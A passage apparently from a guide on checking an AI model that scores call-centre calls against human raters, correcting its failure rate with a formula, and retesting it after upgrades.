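Staff should then compare verdicts item by item. In *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026), a model and a human rater judged narrow goals separately and agreed with a kappa of 0.84 to 0.92. Broader judgements can be harder to agree on. *Rating the Raters* (2026) compared models with the median human rating of online comments, and average kappa ranged from 0.92 for respect to 0.70 for hate speech.

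If an item scores badly, the call centre can reword the prompt. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (2026) suggests using software to search for the scoring instructions that produce the closest match to human labels. The call centre should keep part of the reference set out of that search, since a prompt can fit the calls used to tune it and do worse on new ones.

Known error rates can also correct an overall result. If the model catches a share c of bad calls and wrongly fails a share f of good ones, then

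true failure rate = (reported failure rate − f) / (c − f)

In the earlier example, the model failed 10.4% of calls, with c at 94% and f at 6%. The formula gives (0.104 − 0.06) / (0.94 − 0.06) = 0.05, which is the correct 5%. A manager could use this figure for the whole call centre, but it doesn't show which of the failed calls were good, so it can't make an individual agent's score fair.

The call centre has to repeat these tests whenever the model, prompt or scorecard changes. *Rating the Raters* found that models differed in severity, and that severity correlated with general capability (0.52 across 34 models). An upgrade could therefore change every agent's score even if their work stayed the same, much as a new scoring rule changed the accuracy rate at the IRS.

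Running the old and new versions on the same calls would reveal such a change, but equal averages don't show that the versions agree. Two versions that are each right 94% of the time can still disagree on as many as 12% of calls. People should score the calls on which the versions disagree, to see which is right, and a sample of those on which they agree, in case both make the same mistake. The call centre should also repeat the test with altered names and phrases, because a more accurate model isn't necessarily more consistent.
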